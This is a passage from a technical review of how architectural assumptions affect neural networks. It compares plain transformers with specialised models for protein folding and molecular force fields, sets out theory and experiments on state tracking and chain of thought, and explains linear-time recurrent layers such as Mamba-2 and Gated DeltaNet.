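
Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished structure). The network takes the mixture, the sequence and t as input and learns to predict x − ε, the direction in which the atoms should move. To fold a new protein, the program starts from noise and moves the atoms in small steps along the predicted directions.

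SimpleFold consists of standard transformer blocks. A few layers process the atoms, many more process the residues, and a few others turn the result back into atoms. A frozen copy of the protein language model ESM2, with 3 billion parameters, supplies a description of each residue. Wang and colleagues randomly rotated the training structures and left the network to learn rotational symmetry from them. They trained six versions, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters.

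The design still includes some knowledge of proteins. Atoms attend only to atoms of nearby residues in the chain, and their position encoding uses a standard shape for each amino acid, generated by a rule-based chemistry program. A second term in the loss compares distances between atoms in the predicted and true structures. Rotating a structure doesn't change these distances, so the term rewards the right shape in any orientation.

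The two tests were CAMEO22, with 183 proteins, and the harder CASP14, with 70. The TM-score measures how well the overall shape matches the experiment, and LDDT measures how well local distances match. Both measures have a perfect score of 1. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are versions of AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold that other researchers had retrained to generate structures from noise, as SimpleFold does.

| Model | TM-score, CAMEO22 | TM-score, CASP14 | LDDT, CAMEO22 | LDDT, CASP14 |
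|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.778 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.792 | 0.637 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | 0.837 | 0.720 | 0.773 | 0.666 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | 0.803 | 0.611 | 0.721 | 0.537 |
| AlphaFlow | 0.840 | 0.740 | 0.741 | 0.632 |
| ESMFlow | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.696 | 0.525 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison for SimpleFold because both get their sequence information from a language model. ESMFold is slightly better on the easier set and SimpleFold on the harder one, so with enough data a plain transformer can perform nearly as well without triangle updates.

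AlphaFold 2 is far ahead of both on CASP14. Its alignments may explain much of this, since RoseTTAFold2, which also uses them, scored 0.802. The training method matters too, because these benchmarks usually accept one correct structure per protein, which favours models trained to give a single answer. AlphaFold 2's score fell from 0.845 to 0.740 when it was retrained as AlphaFlow, which generates structures. Generative models have an advantage when a protein has several shapes. For proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule, the largest SimpleFold scored 0.893 on a measure of how well its samples covered both shapes, against 0.864 for AlphaFlow.

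Larger versions did better, mainly on CASP14, but the gains shrank. Going from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters raised the average CASP14 TM-score only from 0.712 to 0.720, even though the largest model was trained on about four times as much data.

### Assumptions in the training data

The 3-billion-parameter SimpleFold trained on about 9 million structures, of which only about 160,000 came from experiments. The rest, more than 98 per cent, were predictions from AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, which both use triangle updates and rotation-aware modules.

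Wang and colleagues also kept only the earlier models' high-confidence predictions. This removed many bad structures but biased the data towards proteins that the specialised models predicted well. In the final stage of training they used only the experimental structures and about 270,000 AlphaFold 2 predictions, so even then most examples were predictions.

SimpleFold may have picked up some of the specialised models' assumptions from these examples, as the image transformer DeiT probably did from its convolutional teacher. The benchmark scores therefore show that a plain transformer can come close to specialised models by learning from them, but not that folding needs no special architecture. SimpleFold might not have reached the same scores from experimental structures alone, since the image results suggest that it would have struggled with so few examples.

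Zhou, Lu and colleagues at ByteDance use this transfer deliberately in *SeedFold* (2025). They point out that the transformer in AlphaFold 3 lacks the symmetries of the module it replaced, and cite the finding of Dosovitskiy and colleagues that transformers generalise poorly from small image collections. To compensate, they ran AlphaFold 2 on millions more sequences and trained their model on the predicted structures. When they removed these single-chain predictions partway through training, accuracy on single chains fell immediately.

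### Wider pairs and cheaper triangles

SeedFold uses AlphaFold 3's general-purpose transformer but keeps the pair representation and triangle updates. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 26.5 million structures, 147 times the number of experimental ones, and tried three ways to enlarge it. Widening the pair representation from 128 to 256 numbers helped most, and widening it again to 512 helped less. Doubling the layers that process the pairs, from 48 to 96, gave a smaller gain. Doubling the transformer layers in the structure module, from 24 to 48, gave the smallest.

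That ranking is evidence against the idea that extra compute is best used on plain transformer layers. Zhou and colleagues think that the pair representation already largely determines the structure by the time it reaches the transformer, which only has to translate it into coordinates. Their final model has 923 million parameters. They also built a variant, SeedFold-Linear, with an approximation of triangle attention that takes less compute. The comparison below uses FoldBench, a set of structures published after January 2023. The first row gives LDDT, and the others give the percentage of successful predictions.

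| Task | AlphaFold 3 | SeedFold | SeedFold-Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single protein chains | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Protein with protein | 72.9 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| Antibody with its target | 47.9 | 53.2 | 46.9 |
| Protein with small molecule | 64.9 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Protein with RNA | 62.3 | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| Protein with DNA | 79.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 |

SeedFold beats AlphaFold 3 on four of these six tasks and loses clearly on DNA. SimpleFold's tests use single chains and different benchmarks, so its scores cannot be compared with these. The models in the table hardly differ on single chains but differ more where two molecules meet.

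Interfaces are also where Moradzadeh and colleagues, at Nvidia and the University of Washington, found that triangle operations were hardest to replace. Their substitute, TriHyena, uses a long convolution along the chain. To update the pair (i, j), it combines the vectors for (i, k) and (k, i) and weights them by a learned filter. The filter depends only on how far k is from j in the sequence, so TriHyena never uses the third side of the triangle, the pair (j, k). The number of steps grows with L² log L for a chain of L residues. For 2,048 residues, that is about 46 million steps, compared with 8.6 billion for the full triangle. The measured gain is much smaller because GPUs run the ordinary operations efficiently, but training at this length was up to seven times as fast as with triangle attention.

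TriHyena was tested in a shortened training run of RoseTTAFold 3, a relative of AlphaFold 3 whose blocks each have two triangle multiplications and two triangle attentions. Replacing the attentions with TriHyena did not lower accuracy. On 1,206 held-out structures, the LDDT for proteins was 0.644, against 0.641 for the original, and the scores for interfaces were also about the same. When TriHyena replaced the multiplications too, the protein score fell only to 0.629, but the score for interfaces between proteins fell from 0.290 to 0.251, and the score for interfaces between proteins and small molecules fell from 0.425 to 0.386.

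Triangle attention was thus dispensable, but interfaces may need multiplication over all three sides of the triangle. The drop could also have other causes. The models trained on pieces of 256 tokens, while the test structures had up to 1,100, and the offset between residues in different chains depends on the arbitrary order of the chains.

### A plain transformer on 4 million molecules

Protein models had to rely on predicted structures because experimental ones are scarce. Chemists can instead compute training data. Density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics, gives the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, but it is slow, so researchers train networks to imitate it. The Open Molecules 2025 collection contains about 100 million such calculations, covering systems from biomolecules to metal complexes and battery electrolytes. Because the labels come from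 physics calculations and not from a specialised network, a model trained on them does not inherit a teacher network's architectural assumptions.

Most networks for this task connect each atom to its neighbours within a fixed radius, typically 6 to 12 ångströms, and pass messages along these links. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed the links. They used the architecture of the language model Llama 2 without its position encoding, left its attention unchanged, and gave it the type and raw coordinates of each atom. They trained models on 4 million structures from the collection, first to predict positions, forces and energies as tokens, and then to predict forces and energies as continuous numbers. In both stages they rotated the molecules at random.

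After training, attention between atoms fell off with distance. In the early layers, the weight was roughly proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance, like the electrostatic force between two charges. In later layers it was closer to 1/r, like the electrostatic energy. The early-layer decline began at about the distance where designers of message-passing networks set a fixed cutoff. In later layers, isolated atoms attended over longer distances than tightly packed ones, which a fixed cutoff does not allow.

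It is not obvious that dot products can produce such a curve, and Kreiman and colleagues sketch how they might. If a token's vector contains the atom's position r_i and its squared length, suitable query and key matrices give the score

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sigma\,(2\,r_i \cdot r_j - \lVert r_i \rVert^2 - \lVert r_j \rVert^2) = -\sigma\,\lVert r_i - r_j \rVert^2$$

where σ is a positive number that differs from head to head. The softmax raises e to this score, so the weight follows a bell curve in the distance. Several heads with different values of σ can then add up to a power law, because

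$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \int_0^\infty e^{-r^2 t}\,dt \approx \sum_h w_h\, e^{-\sigma_h r^2}$$

The resemblance to electrostatics is suggestive but loose. The curves are averages over heads, some of which attended mainly to the nearest atom and one of which attended more to distant atoms than to near ones. Attention weights are also not forces, and attention would decline somewhat with distance in any network for which nearby atoms were more useful. In a more convincing second experiment, Kreiman and colleagues assigned real molecular shapes invented energies that fell off as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴. The exponent of the trained attention closely followed the exponent of the invented law, and came closer to it as the model and the data grew.

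The network also learned the symmetry well. Rotating a molecule and then predicting its forces gave almost the same result as predicting the forces and then rotating them, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (an angle of less than about 8 degrees).

Kreiman and colleagues compared a transformer of 1 billion parameters with eSEN, a leading equivariant network of 6 million. Each took about 10²⁰ operations to train on the same data. On new molecular compositions, the transformer's average energy error was 9 per cent lower, at 118 millielectronvolts (meV) against 130. Its average force error was 41 per cent higher, at 18.35 meV per ångström against 13.01. It is fair to call the transformer competitive, though forces matter more for simulating how molecules move. The transformer was also faster, despite having over 160 times as many parameters. It processed a 100-atom system in 17 milliseconds,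 compared with 26 for eSEN, because GPUs and their software suit its dense matrix multiplications.

Predicting forces directly can also make a simulation's energy drift. Real forces are the slope of the energy, so a simulation that uses them conserves energy, but separately predicted forces may not match that slope. Further training fixed the drift for the five molecules tested, but that training was less stable.

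### Steeper curves with more symmetry

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) used the same collection and reached an opposing conclusion. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million electrically neutral molecules, mostly in a single pass through the data, and fitted the form of scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for text. The first network has no built-in rotational symmetry. EGNN carries vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN carries higher-order tensors. The last column is calculated from the compute exponent.

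| Network | Exponent for data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.403 | 6 times |

The compute exponents agree with the other two columns. If the loss follows a power law with exponent β in data and α in model size, and compute is proportional to data times model size, then the best split of a compute budget between data and model size gives a compute exponent of αβ/(α + β). For the unconstrained network that is 0.28 × 0.31 / 0.59, or about 0.147, close to the measured 0.142.

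The exponents are further apart than those of LSTMs and transformers on text, so the gap in loss widens with scale. If assumptions helped only while data were scarce, the gap would narrow. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time in GPU-hours and found the same ranking. Within eSEN, raising the highest tensor order from 2 to 4 made the curve even steeper.

Training on rotated molecules did not improve the unconstrained network's scaling exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the network on 1 per cent of the data for 100 passes, random rotations prevented overfitting and restored the exponent to 0.14, but the gap to eSEN kept growing. They also tried a loss that penalised errors on five rotated versions of every molecule. With this loss, the network used data somewhat more efficiently, but each step took six times as much compute, and the exponent for compute did not change.

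### Why the two studies disagree

The unconstrained network in the table is a message-passing network, not a transformer, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh saw instability when they scaled up plain transformers on this task. Its design assumes nothing about rotation, but it does assume that neighbouring atoms matter most. It also got worse with depth, a known problem when atoms repeatedly average their neighbours' messages, so the researchers kept it shallow and made it wider. Its flat curve could therefore reflect the weakness of this particular network rather than the lack of symmetry.

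Kreiman and colleagues had trouble with stability too. Training sometimes broke down in the second stage, and they had to resume it at half the learning rate. They also needed batches of more than 1,024 structures and limits on gradient size. As with translation and images, there is no sign that the plain transformer was easier to train than its rivals.

The studies also differ in scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh enlarged each network until it filled the 40 gigabytes of a single GPU, whereas the billion-parameter transformer took about 750 GPU-hours. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared exponents, while Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at only one budget. Both results could be right, because two curves with different slopes can lie close together at one point.

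A rough calculation suggests that the unconstrained network does not represent a transformer well. If the curves fitted by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh are extended to 10²⁰ operations, the network's loss is about 27 times eSEN's, whereas the transformer's force error with that many operations was 1.4 times eSEN's. The two comparisons used different data, training and error measures, and the curves may not hold that far, but these problems alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

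Lippmann and Hamprecht call the evidence conflicting and advise against a blanket rule in either direction. They also cite results in which training on rotated copies gave better accuracy on small datasets, while a method with rotational symmetry built in improved faster as the data grew, the opposite of what happened with convolution and images.

### Rotated copies and colliding objects

Neither study of molecules compared how a plain transformer and an equivariant network scale. Brehmer and colleagues at Qualcomm had made that comparison on another physical problem. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, then trained networks to predict where the objects' surfaces would be at the next moment. They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which represents positions, directions and rotations in a form that respects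 the symmetry. Because both use attention between all tokens, this is a cleaner test of equivariance than a comparison with a message-passing network.

One experiment compared an equivariant model with a plain transformer at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations, varying the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant model was much better when data were scarce. Randomly rotating and shifting the scenes closed that gap, provided the plain transformer could go over the data thousands of times.

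With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still won at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, with about half the loss. In that setting rotated copies cannot help, since every scene is new anyway. The fitted laws were

$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

where C is the compute. The exponents are the same within the margin of error, so here symmetry bought a constant factor and not the widening gap that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found. The separate exponents did differ. The equivariant model gained more from additional training data (0.734 against 0.379) and less from additional parameters (0.348 against 0.909), and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Brehmer and colleagues studied a single task, and both of their models had some help with it, including a final step that forces each object to move as one rigid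 piece.

A constant-factor advantage can still be large. On its own scaling curve, the plain transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss and match the equivariant model. But that figure counts nominal operations, and the equivariant model's many small operations kept the GPUs less busy. Two models with the same nominal count could differ by as much as ten times in training time. Most of the saving could disappear unless someone writes faster software for the equivariant layers, which the plain transformer already has for its own.

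## State tracking, where recurrent networks need less data

For some tasks, the recurrent network's assumption that the same update applies at every step is exactly true, as rotational symmetry is for molecules.

State tracking means following something that changes step by step, such as the position on a chessboard after a series of moves or the value of a variable as a program runs. Another example is adding a list of digits modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of the sum. For the list 7, 5, 9, 4, 8, the running total goes 7, 2, 1, 5, 3. Each new total depends only on the previous total and the next digit, so a table of 100 entries (ten totals by ten digits) covers lists of any length. With binary digits and modulo 2, the task is parity, which is finding whether the number of ones is odd or even.

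A recurrent network can add a list of digits by keeping the running total in its hidden state and applying one rule at every step. A transformer with six layers has only six rounds of attention, however long the list is. It could add neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, but this takes five rounds for 30 digits and ten for 1,000. For parity, which is whether a list of bits has an odd or even number of ones, it could instead average all the bits in one attention head and let a feed-forward network compute the answer from the average. Changing one bit shifts the average by 0.1 in a list of ten but by only 0.001 in a list of 1,000, and the feed-forward network has to give the opposite answer each time.

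### What the theorems rule out

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves theorems about this difficulty for parity. The stronger theorem assumes hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score. A small share of the input bits can be set so that they draw every head's attention. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the input is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must make mistakes on long inputs. This holds for parameters of any size, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed.

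The theorem for ordinary softmax attention is weaker. If the parameters are fixed and the network's functions are smooth, changing one of n bits moves the final vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. The probabilities the network assigns to odd and even therefore grow closer as the input gets longer, and the loss approaches that of guessing. A recurrent network can flip its hidden state at every 1, so it doesn't have this problem at any length.

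A probability only slightly above one half still gives the right answer, though. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it recognised parity perfectly, and used layer normalisation to bring the loss as close to zero as they liked. A transformer can therefore compute parity, but training rarely finds the solution for long inputs. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, cite the explanation that when every bit can change the answer, the only good parameter settings are very sharp minima, where a small change to the parameters ruins the result. Hahn also points out that the limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs. For any maximum length, some transformer gets every case right.

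Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a broader limit for transformers with softmax attention. They showed that if the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can compute only what a threshold circuit of fixed depth can. Such a circuit consists of layers of yes-or-no gates, each of which checks whether at least some number k of its inputs are on. The circuit may have more gates for longer inputs, but not more layers. It can still compute parity, since it can check in parallel whether there is exactly one 1, exactly three, exactly five and so on. However, if a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true, it can't track some other kinds of state, such as the arrangement of five objects that are shuffled repeatedly. Unlike a sum, the final arrangement depends on the order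 of the shuffles, so counting how many times each shuffle occurs isn't enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that these limits come from parallelism itself, and that any network as parallel as the transformer will have similar ones. If so, the property that made transformers faster to train than recurrent translators also makes them worse at state tracking. They add that the limits could help learning by narrowing the range of possible solutions, but they have no evidence for this.

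### Writing the steps down

A transformer can avoid the limit on depth by writing out intermediate results, called a chain of thought, before answering. In the example above, the model would write 7, 2, 1, 5, 3. Each new total requires only the last total written and the next digit, and attention can reach both. The written totals serve the same purpose as a recurrent network's hidden state. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this in terms of circuits, where writing an intermediate result resets its depth to zero.

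*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. The table includes a tighter limit for short chains from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such theorems.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can compute |
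|---|---|
| None, or about log n | only what a threshold circuit of fixed depth can |
| About n | at least every task with a fixed, finite set of states |
| Up to a power of n, such as n² or n³ | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of n |

The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention, a mask that also hides the current token, and a slightly modified layer normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can imitate any computer program given unlimited written steps. They also show that the precision assumption matters. If precision stays fixed while the input grows, a transformer without written steps can do no more than a circuit without counting gates, which cannot compute parity.

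These theorems describe what some setting of the parameters could do on very long inputs. A developer also needs to know how much training data it takes to find that setting for inputs of ordinary length.

### How many examples each network needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured this at Qualcomm with more than 200,000 training runs. They compared a transformer with six layers of width 256, a one-layer LSTM of width 768, and a dense state-space model of width 256. The dense state-space model is a recurrent network that multiplies its state by a matrix chosen by the current input:

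$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}$$

The main task was to add lists of up to 5, 10, 20 or 30 numbers modulo a number between 2 and 100. For each setting, the researchers searched for the smallest training set from which a network learned the task. At each size they tried three learning rates with five random seeds each, and counted the task as learned if at least one of the 15 runs reached almost zero loss on new sequences. The test sequences had the same mix of lengths as the training ones, so no network was tested on a length it had not trained on.

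The networks learned from three kinds of training target. For the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5, the first target was only the final total, 0. For the second, the network read the whole list and then wrote out all the running totals: 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. For the third, it gave the running total at each number as it read the list. The table shows how many training sequences each network needed for addition modulo 10, with list lengths drawn evenly from 2 up to the maximum.

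| Training target | Longest list | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final total only | 5 | not learned | 2,200 | 573 |
| Final total only | 30 | not learned | not learned | not learned |
| All totals, written after the list | 5 | 427 | 14,300 | 12,500 |
| All totals, written after the list | 30 | 4,000 | not learned | not learned |
| A total beside each number | 5 | 1,700 | 447 | 148 |
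| A total beside each number | 30 | not learned | 232 | 27 |

Without intermediate totals, the transformer could not learn even lists of up to five digits. It learned lists of up to 30 only when trained to write the totals after the list. The recurrent networks did badly in that version, probably because they have to remember the whole list before they can start writing. They did best with a total beside each number, which matches how their hidden state changes. With each network trained on its best target, the transformer needed about 17 times as many sequences as the LSTM to learn lists of up to 30, and about 150 times as many as the dense state-space model.

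Without intermediate totals, the transformer was probably memorizing parity examples instead of learning the rule. For lists of up to ten bits, it needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of the 2,044 such lists that exist, while the LSTM needed 21. For lists of up to 20 bits, the transformer failed even when it could train on nearly all of the 2.1 million that exist, while the LSTM needed 64 examples. But the LSTM never learned addition modulo 20 or higher from final totals alone.

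In the image experiments, weak assumptions made the transformer less accurate on small datasets, and more data closed the gap. Here the gap widens as the lists get longer. The transformer needed more sequences for longer lists, while the recurrent networks needed fewer, at least when they had a total beside each number, because each sequence then contains more examples of the same rule.

### A separate solution for each length

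The transformer needed more data mostly because it had to handle many lengths at once. When every list had 30 digits, it needed only 70 sequences to learn addition modulo 10 with written totals. When the lengths ranged from 2 to 30, it needed 4,000.

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a sharing factor:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

N_n is the number of examples a network needs when it trains only on lists of length n, and N_joint is the number a single network needs to learn all lengths up to L. κ is well above 1 if practice at one length helps with the others, and about 1 if the network learns each length separately.

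For addition modulo 5, the recurrent networks had factors far above 1 with final totals and with a total beside each number. The transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every version. With written totals it was 0.28, meaning that one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as much data as separate transformers for each length combined. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this destructive interference and think the solutions for different lengths compete for the network's capacity.

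The cause may be how the transformer finds the next digit in the list, which it needs to write the next total. If all lists have the same length, that digit is always the same number of places back, so a head can learn one fixed offset. With mixed lengths, the offset changes from list to list. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the low factors in the other two versions.

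The pattern held when the task was composing shuffles of five objects, where order matters. It also held for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, which use a newer position encoding. Mamba, a linear-time recurrent design, shared somewhat more between lengths than the transformer when it did not write the totals afterwards, but far less than the LSTM.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested lists twice as long as any in training. The transformers scored at or barely above chance in every version, including the one with written totals. When each number had a total beside it and the lengths were evenly mixed, both recurrent networks were perfect for moduli up to 20, because they had learned the rule, which works at any length. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the tendency to learn such a rule an "induction bias", after proof by induction. The term is unrelated to induction heads, which copy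 repeated text.

The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the ratios probably do not apply to large language models. The test of written totals was also easier than real use. When Ebrahimi and colleagues measured the loss, they gave the network the correct earlier totals, so a mistake in one total could not cause mistakes in later ones.

### Replacing the transformer's fixed functions

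State tracking is one of several simple algorithmic tasks that transformers learn badly. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small change to the design would help. A transformer is close to a simple linear model apart from a few fixed non-linear functions. The most important of these are the softmax in attention and the feed-forward part's GeLU, a smooth version of the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Teney and colleagues replaced them with curves made of short straight segments, whose shapes are learned during training.

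To stop the curve from memorising examples, they trained it on data held back from the rest of the network and shared it across several networks with different random starting points. They then froze the curve and trained new transformers from scratch in the usual way. The frozen curve was now part of the architecture, so they could try a curve from one task on another.

The experiments used eight small algorithmic tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, checking whether brackets balance, and nested arithmetic modulo 7. The new networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast. On nested arithmetic, they also solved test cases that the standard transformer got wrong even after fitting its training data perfectly. Their results varied less between random seeds. The largest limitation was that the activation curves rarely helped on other tasks. A curve for ordinary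 addition worked for addition with the digits reversed, but many curves did worse than the standard GeLU on unrelated tasks.

The gains were much smaller on English text and computer code. On a collection of simple children's stories, the share of tokens predicted correctly rose by less than one percentage point for most model sizes and by a little over two points for the two largest. Code benefited somewhat more than prose, which fits the idea that code is closer to the algorithmic tasks. For text and code, the curves did carry over between datasets.

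Teney and colleagues also ran tests on web text against a strong, heavily tuned baseline. They learned a curve with a two-layer model and reused it in deeper ones. At 12 layers and 162 million parameters, it lowered the loss from 3.72 to 3.68, about as much as the baseline improved when it grew from 10 layers to 12. At two layers it made no difference. Training the largest model took almost three times as long with the exact curve, but a polynomial approximation worked about as well at nearly the usual speed.

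These results suggest that the standard transformer is a good general compromise. Its functions are close to optimal for text and code but far from optimal for each algorithmic task. On text, learned replacements for attention's softmax at best matched it, and those that started as a softmax barely changed during training. This is some evidence that attention itself suits language, rather than just training stably.

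Teney and colleagues never optimised an activation function for several tasks at once, so a better compromise between text and arithmetic might exist. They also searched only a small family of designs. Changing the GeLU cannot give a transformer a hidden state, so their method could not have found the recurrent network's advantage at state tracking. Their models were tiny by current standards, and they acknowledge that the differences might disappear with more data.

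Hahn offered one reason why a weakness at algorithmic tasks might matter little for text. People use nested structures only in limited ways and struggle to follow sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, so a network that cannot track deep nesting may still predict nearly everything people write.

### The price of written steps

For tasks like the running total, this weakness probably matters little in practice, because current models write out their reasoning or run a program. Writing out the steps also preserves most of the transformer's speed in training, where the correct totals are already in the text. The model has to work step by step only when it is used.

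Amiri and colleagues proved that with hard attention, the chain for parity must also grow in proportion to the length of the input. The same holds for every task with a finite set of states that a fixed-depth circuit without counting gates cannot solve. The proof does not cover softmax attention, but their experiments suggest that trained transformers face a similar limit. They trained transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, leaving some of the running totals out of the chain. Training succeeded when the chain kept at least about every third total, so 500 bits required around 170 written steps. Replacing the totals with meaningless dots helped much less, even when there were far more dots than bits. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, also wrote chains at least proportional to the length of the input.

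A transformer runs a full pass through the network for each token it writes. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, updating one digit this way takes much more computation than the single small step an LSTM needs. Amiri and colleagues mention systems whose chains of thought reached millions of tokens for a single task. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that a transformer with enough steps can solve any problem in the last row of their table, but they note that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

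Using a program is much more efficient. One line of code adds a list of any length modulo 10 without mistakes. The model only has to copy the list into the program, which transformers do well, or point the program to a file. This works when someone can state the updates exactly. It is less useful to an agent that operates a website or controls a robot, because the agent has to work out what has changed from each new screen or camera image. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect learning from outcomes alone to be even harder in such settings than in their experiments, though they did not test those settings. They also suggest that the growing need for data may partly explain why language models become less reliable as their context gets very long.

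## Recurrent and hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent networks came back to language modelling because attention requires a lot of computation on long texts. The transformers of 2017 translated single sentences, where comparing every pair of words took little computation. Developers now want models that can process a million tokens of documents or code, and at that length the comparisons take far more computation than the rest of the network.

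### The cost of comparing every pair

An attention layer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Kaplan and colleagues counted the operations. For a transformer with N parameters in its layers, a width of d and a context of n tokens, one token's pass forward through the network takes about

$$C \approx 2N + 2 \times \text{layers} \times n \times d$$

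The first term is the computation for multiplying by the parameter matrices, which does not depend on the length of the text. The second is the computation for attention's comparisons. Since N is about 12 × layers × d², the two terms are equal when n = 12d. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, reaches this point at about 49,000 tokens if its width is 4,096. At a million tokens, the comparisons take about 20 times as much computation as everything else. A mixture of experts with the same width and depth can reach this point at a shorter length, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

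In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues left attention's comparisons between tokens out of their compute estimates because, with a context of 1,024 tokens and GPT-2's width of 1,600, they add only about 5 per cent.

The keys and values that a transformer keeps for earlier tokens also take up memory, and the model rereads this whole cache for each new token it generates. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cache of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters at 128 megabytes after 1,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes after 16,000.

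### A fixed-size state that trains in parallel

Linear-time layers avoid the cache by dropping the softmax. Without it, the output of attention is (QKᵀ)V, and the rules of matrix multiplication allow the same product to be grouped as Q(KᵀV). For 10,000 tokens with keys and values of 128 numbers each, QKᵀ has 100 million entries, while KᵀV has only 16,384. Each token adds its own contribution to KᵀV, so the layer can keep a running total, called the state:

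$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

Here k, v and q are a token's key, value and query, written as row vectors, and o is the output. The state stays the same size no matter how many tokens the model has processed.

*Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman et al., 2026) describes attention and linear-time layers as memories for key-value pairs. Attention stores each pair separately, while a linear-time layer adds them all into one matrix, where they can interfere. Suppose that keys have two entries and values are single numbers. If one token has key (1, 0) and value 5 and another has key (0, 1) and value 3, the linear-time layer's state is (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. A third token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10 adds (6, 8), making the state (11, 11), so the same query now returns 11. Attention would still have all three pairs and could put nearly all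 its weight on the first.

Newer designs reduce the interference. Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the layer can learn when to forget. Gated DeltaNet also looks up what the decayed state already returns for the new key, and writes only the difference:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t^{\top}\,(v_t - k_t\, \alpha_t S_{t-1})$$

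where α is the decay and β is the strength of the write. In the example, with both set to 1, the state (5, 3) returns 5.4 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so the layer writes only the missing 4.6. The state becomes (7.76, 6.68). It returns exactly 10 for the new key and 7.76 for the old one, which is still wrong but much closer to 5. The mLSTM, the layer used in the xLSTM language models below, belongs to the same family and has learned gates for writing and forgetting.

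The classic LSTM could not train in parallel because its gates depend on its previous hidden state. In Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, the decays, keys and values depend only on the layer's input, which is available for all positions at once in training. The update is also linear in the state, so it can be written out in full. For four tokens in Mamba-2,

$$S_4 = \alpha_4\alpha_3\alpha_2\, k_1^{\top}v_1 + \alpha_4\alpha_3\, k_2^{\top}v_2 + \alpha_4\, k_3^{\top}v_3 + k_4^{\top}v_4$$

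A chip can compute these terms in any order and add them in pairs, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 tokens. When the model generates text, it switches to the step-by-step form, where each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. The linear update also restricts the model, and on running totals Mamba transferred much less of what it learned between list lengths than the LSTM did.

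### The xLSTM scaling study

Early linear-time designs did not scale well. Performer, for instance, had nearly stopped improving at the larger sizes in the 2022 comparison of ten architectures. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested a newer design much more thoroughly in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. They trained 292 transformers built like Llama 2 and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Most runs had a context of 8,192 tokens, and the operation counts included attention's comparisons between tokens.

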